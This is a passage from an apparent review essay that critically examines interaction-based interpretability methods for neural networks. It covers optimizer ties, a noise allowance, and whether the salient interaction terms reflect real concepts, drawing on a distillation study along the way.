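for any t between 0 and 1. The absolute coefficients always add up to 2, which is the minimum. At t = 0 the two words act separately, and at t = 1 they act only through interactions. Both descriptions have two terms. Where such ties occur, a tiny change in the outputs can tip the optimizer from one description to the other, which could account for some of the instability that Qin and colleagues measured.

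Zhang and colleagues' noise allowance lets the optimizer shift each output by up to 1% of the difference between the model's outputs on the full and empty inputs. A ten-word coefficient is an alternating sum of 1,024 outputs, so these shifts can change it by up to about ten times that difference. The allowance is defensible because a term that disappears after a 1% adjustment is not a reliable finding, but it means that the absence of large terms is partly a result of the procedure.

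The group's best answer is to check whether different networks share terms, as Chen and colleagues and the fine-tuning study both do. Two models with different architectures are unlikely to share a term by chance. Agreement is weaker evidence when both models have been fine-tuned on the same data and analysed with the same optimizer, as in the fine-tuning study, because the optimizer may break a tie the same way for both.

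### Are the terms concepts?

The terms add up to the output at every mask, but this doesn't establish that they are the patterns that make up the model's internal logic, as Qin and colleagues argue it does. Two networks could have the same value function, and so the same terms, but compute it differently. To detect "terrible or awful", one could use a single unit that responds to either word, while the other could compute an effect for each word and subtract a correction when both are present.

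The group has looked for further evidence. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) acknowledge that no theory guarantees that salient terms represent meaningful concepts that carry over to other inputs. They found about 20 to 80 salient terms per input, with considerable overlap between inputs of the same class. In *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled into Symbolic Concepts?*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to language models and found that using more terms usually improved the match with the outputs.

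Ren and colleagues also argue that different inputs activate overlapping sets of terms, because otherwise the network would have to encode an enormous number of patterns. But a large network might encode that many, and the theorem limits only the number of terms for one input. Overlap between inputs makes the terms more useful as a description, since one can then predict something about a new input, although it doesn't show which computation produces the terms.

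The distillation study comes closest to testing whether the terms matter, because Wang and colleagues changed the training by adding a penalty meant to shrink terms with many words. The penalty raised ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers, in most settings. On the test split of the training dataset, the gains ranged from almost nothing to more than 3 points out of 100. To reduce computation, they divide the words at random into two or three groups and treat each group as one feature. A group's own coefficient is then the entire change in output when only that group is present, which includes the effects of single words and pairs. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to shrinking large terms alone.

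Ren and colleagues make more cautious claims than some of the later papers. They set aside the question of what a concept is in the cognitive sense, and say it is still hard to call these interactions the ultimate explanation of a network. They also leave open problems such as how to use the interactions to tell memorization from logical reasoning.
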